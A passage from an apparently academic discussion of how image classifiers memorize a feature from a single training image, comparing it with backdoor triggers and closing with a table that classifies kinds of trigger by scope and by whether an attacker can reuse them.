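The highest of 100 such variable scores would probably be positive even if the letter had no effect, but two other results suggest that the effect is real. In one network trained on MNIST, a unit in the second-to-last layer responded to the letter but not to random patches. Hartley and Tsaftaris also showed greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 to networks trained on digits or clothing. For some of the training images they had marked, adding the letter to these unrelated photographs changed the outputs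 more than adding random patches did. Common methods against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not prevent this.

Other images of the class should have been enough to learn the label, so it may seem odd that the network used the letter at all. The maximum-margin classifier in the linear example gave no weight to a trigger on a correctly labelled example at (1, 1). Training with logistic loss behaves differently. With weights of (1, 0), the model gives that example a probability of only 0.73, and a training step of size 1 raises both weights by 0.27. The feature gains a little weight even though the example did not need it. (This calculation is an inference, and Hartley and Tsaftaris themselves suggest that the network takes a shortcut because the letter makes the image easy to separate from all others.)

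Feldman's measure could miss this kind of memorization. An ordinary image with a letter in the corner would score close to zero, even though the network has stored something it could only have learned from that image.

Hartley and Tsaftaris call backdoor attacks fundamentally different because attackers optimize their triggers to control a model's predictions. But many triggers are as simple as the letter, including Gu and colleagues' single bright pixel. The clearer differences are that many training examples usually carry the trigger, often with wrong labels, and that a backdoor's effect is much stronger. Hartley and Tsaftaris also cite Yang and Chaudhuri, who found that image classifiers learn rare features that occur three or more times. The difference between one occurrence and the dozens in a typical backdoor may be mostly one of degree.

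The letter can be added to any image, and it affected images quite unlike the one that originally contained it. In that respect the network learned a very weak rule, although it memorized the letter from a single example.

| Case | Affected set | Can the attacker add the shared feature to other inputs? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several views of one object | Many photographs of that object | No | Exception for an object |
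| Natural group | Part or most of the group, including unseen members | Usually not, but easily if a word defines the group | Rule for a group, or separate exceptions if the error does not spread |
| Hidden trigger | Open-ended, tested within one class | Yes | Rule |
| Source-specific trigger | Open-ended, mostly within one class | Yes, but it rarely works outside that class | Rule with an extra condition |
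| Input-specific trigger | Open-ended | Not as a fixed pattern, but a generator can make a trigger for each input | Rule about how trigger and input fit together |
| Feature from one training image | Open-ended, but with slight and unreliable effects | Yes | Very weak rule, memorized from one example |
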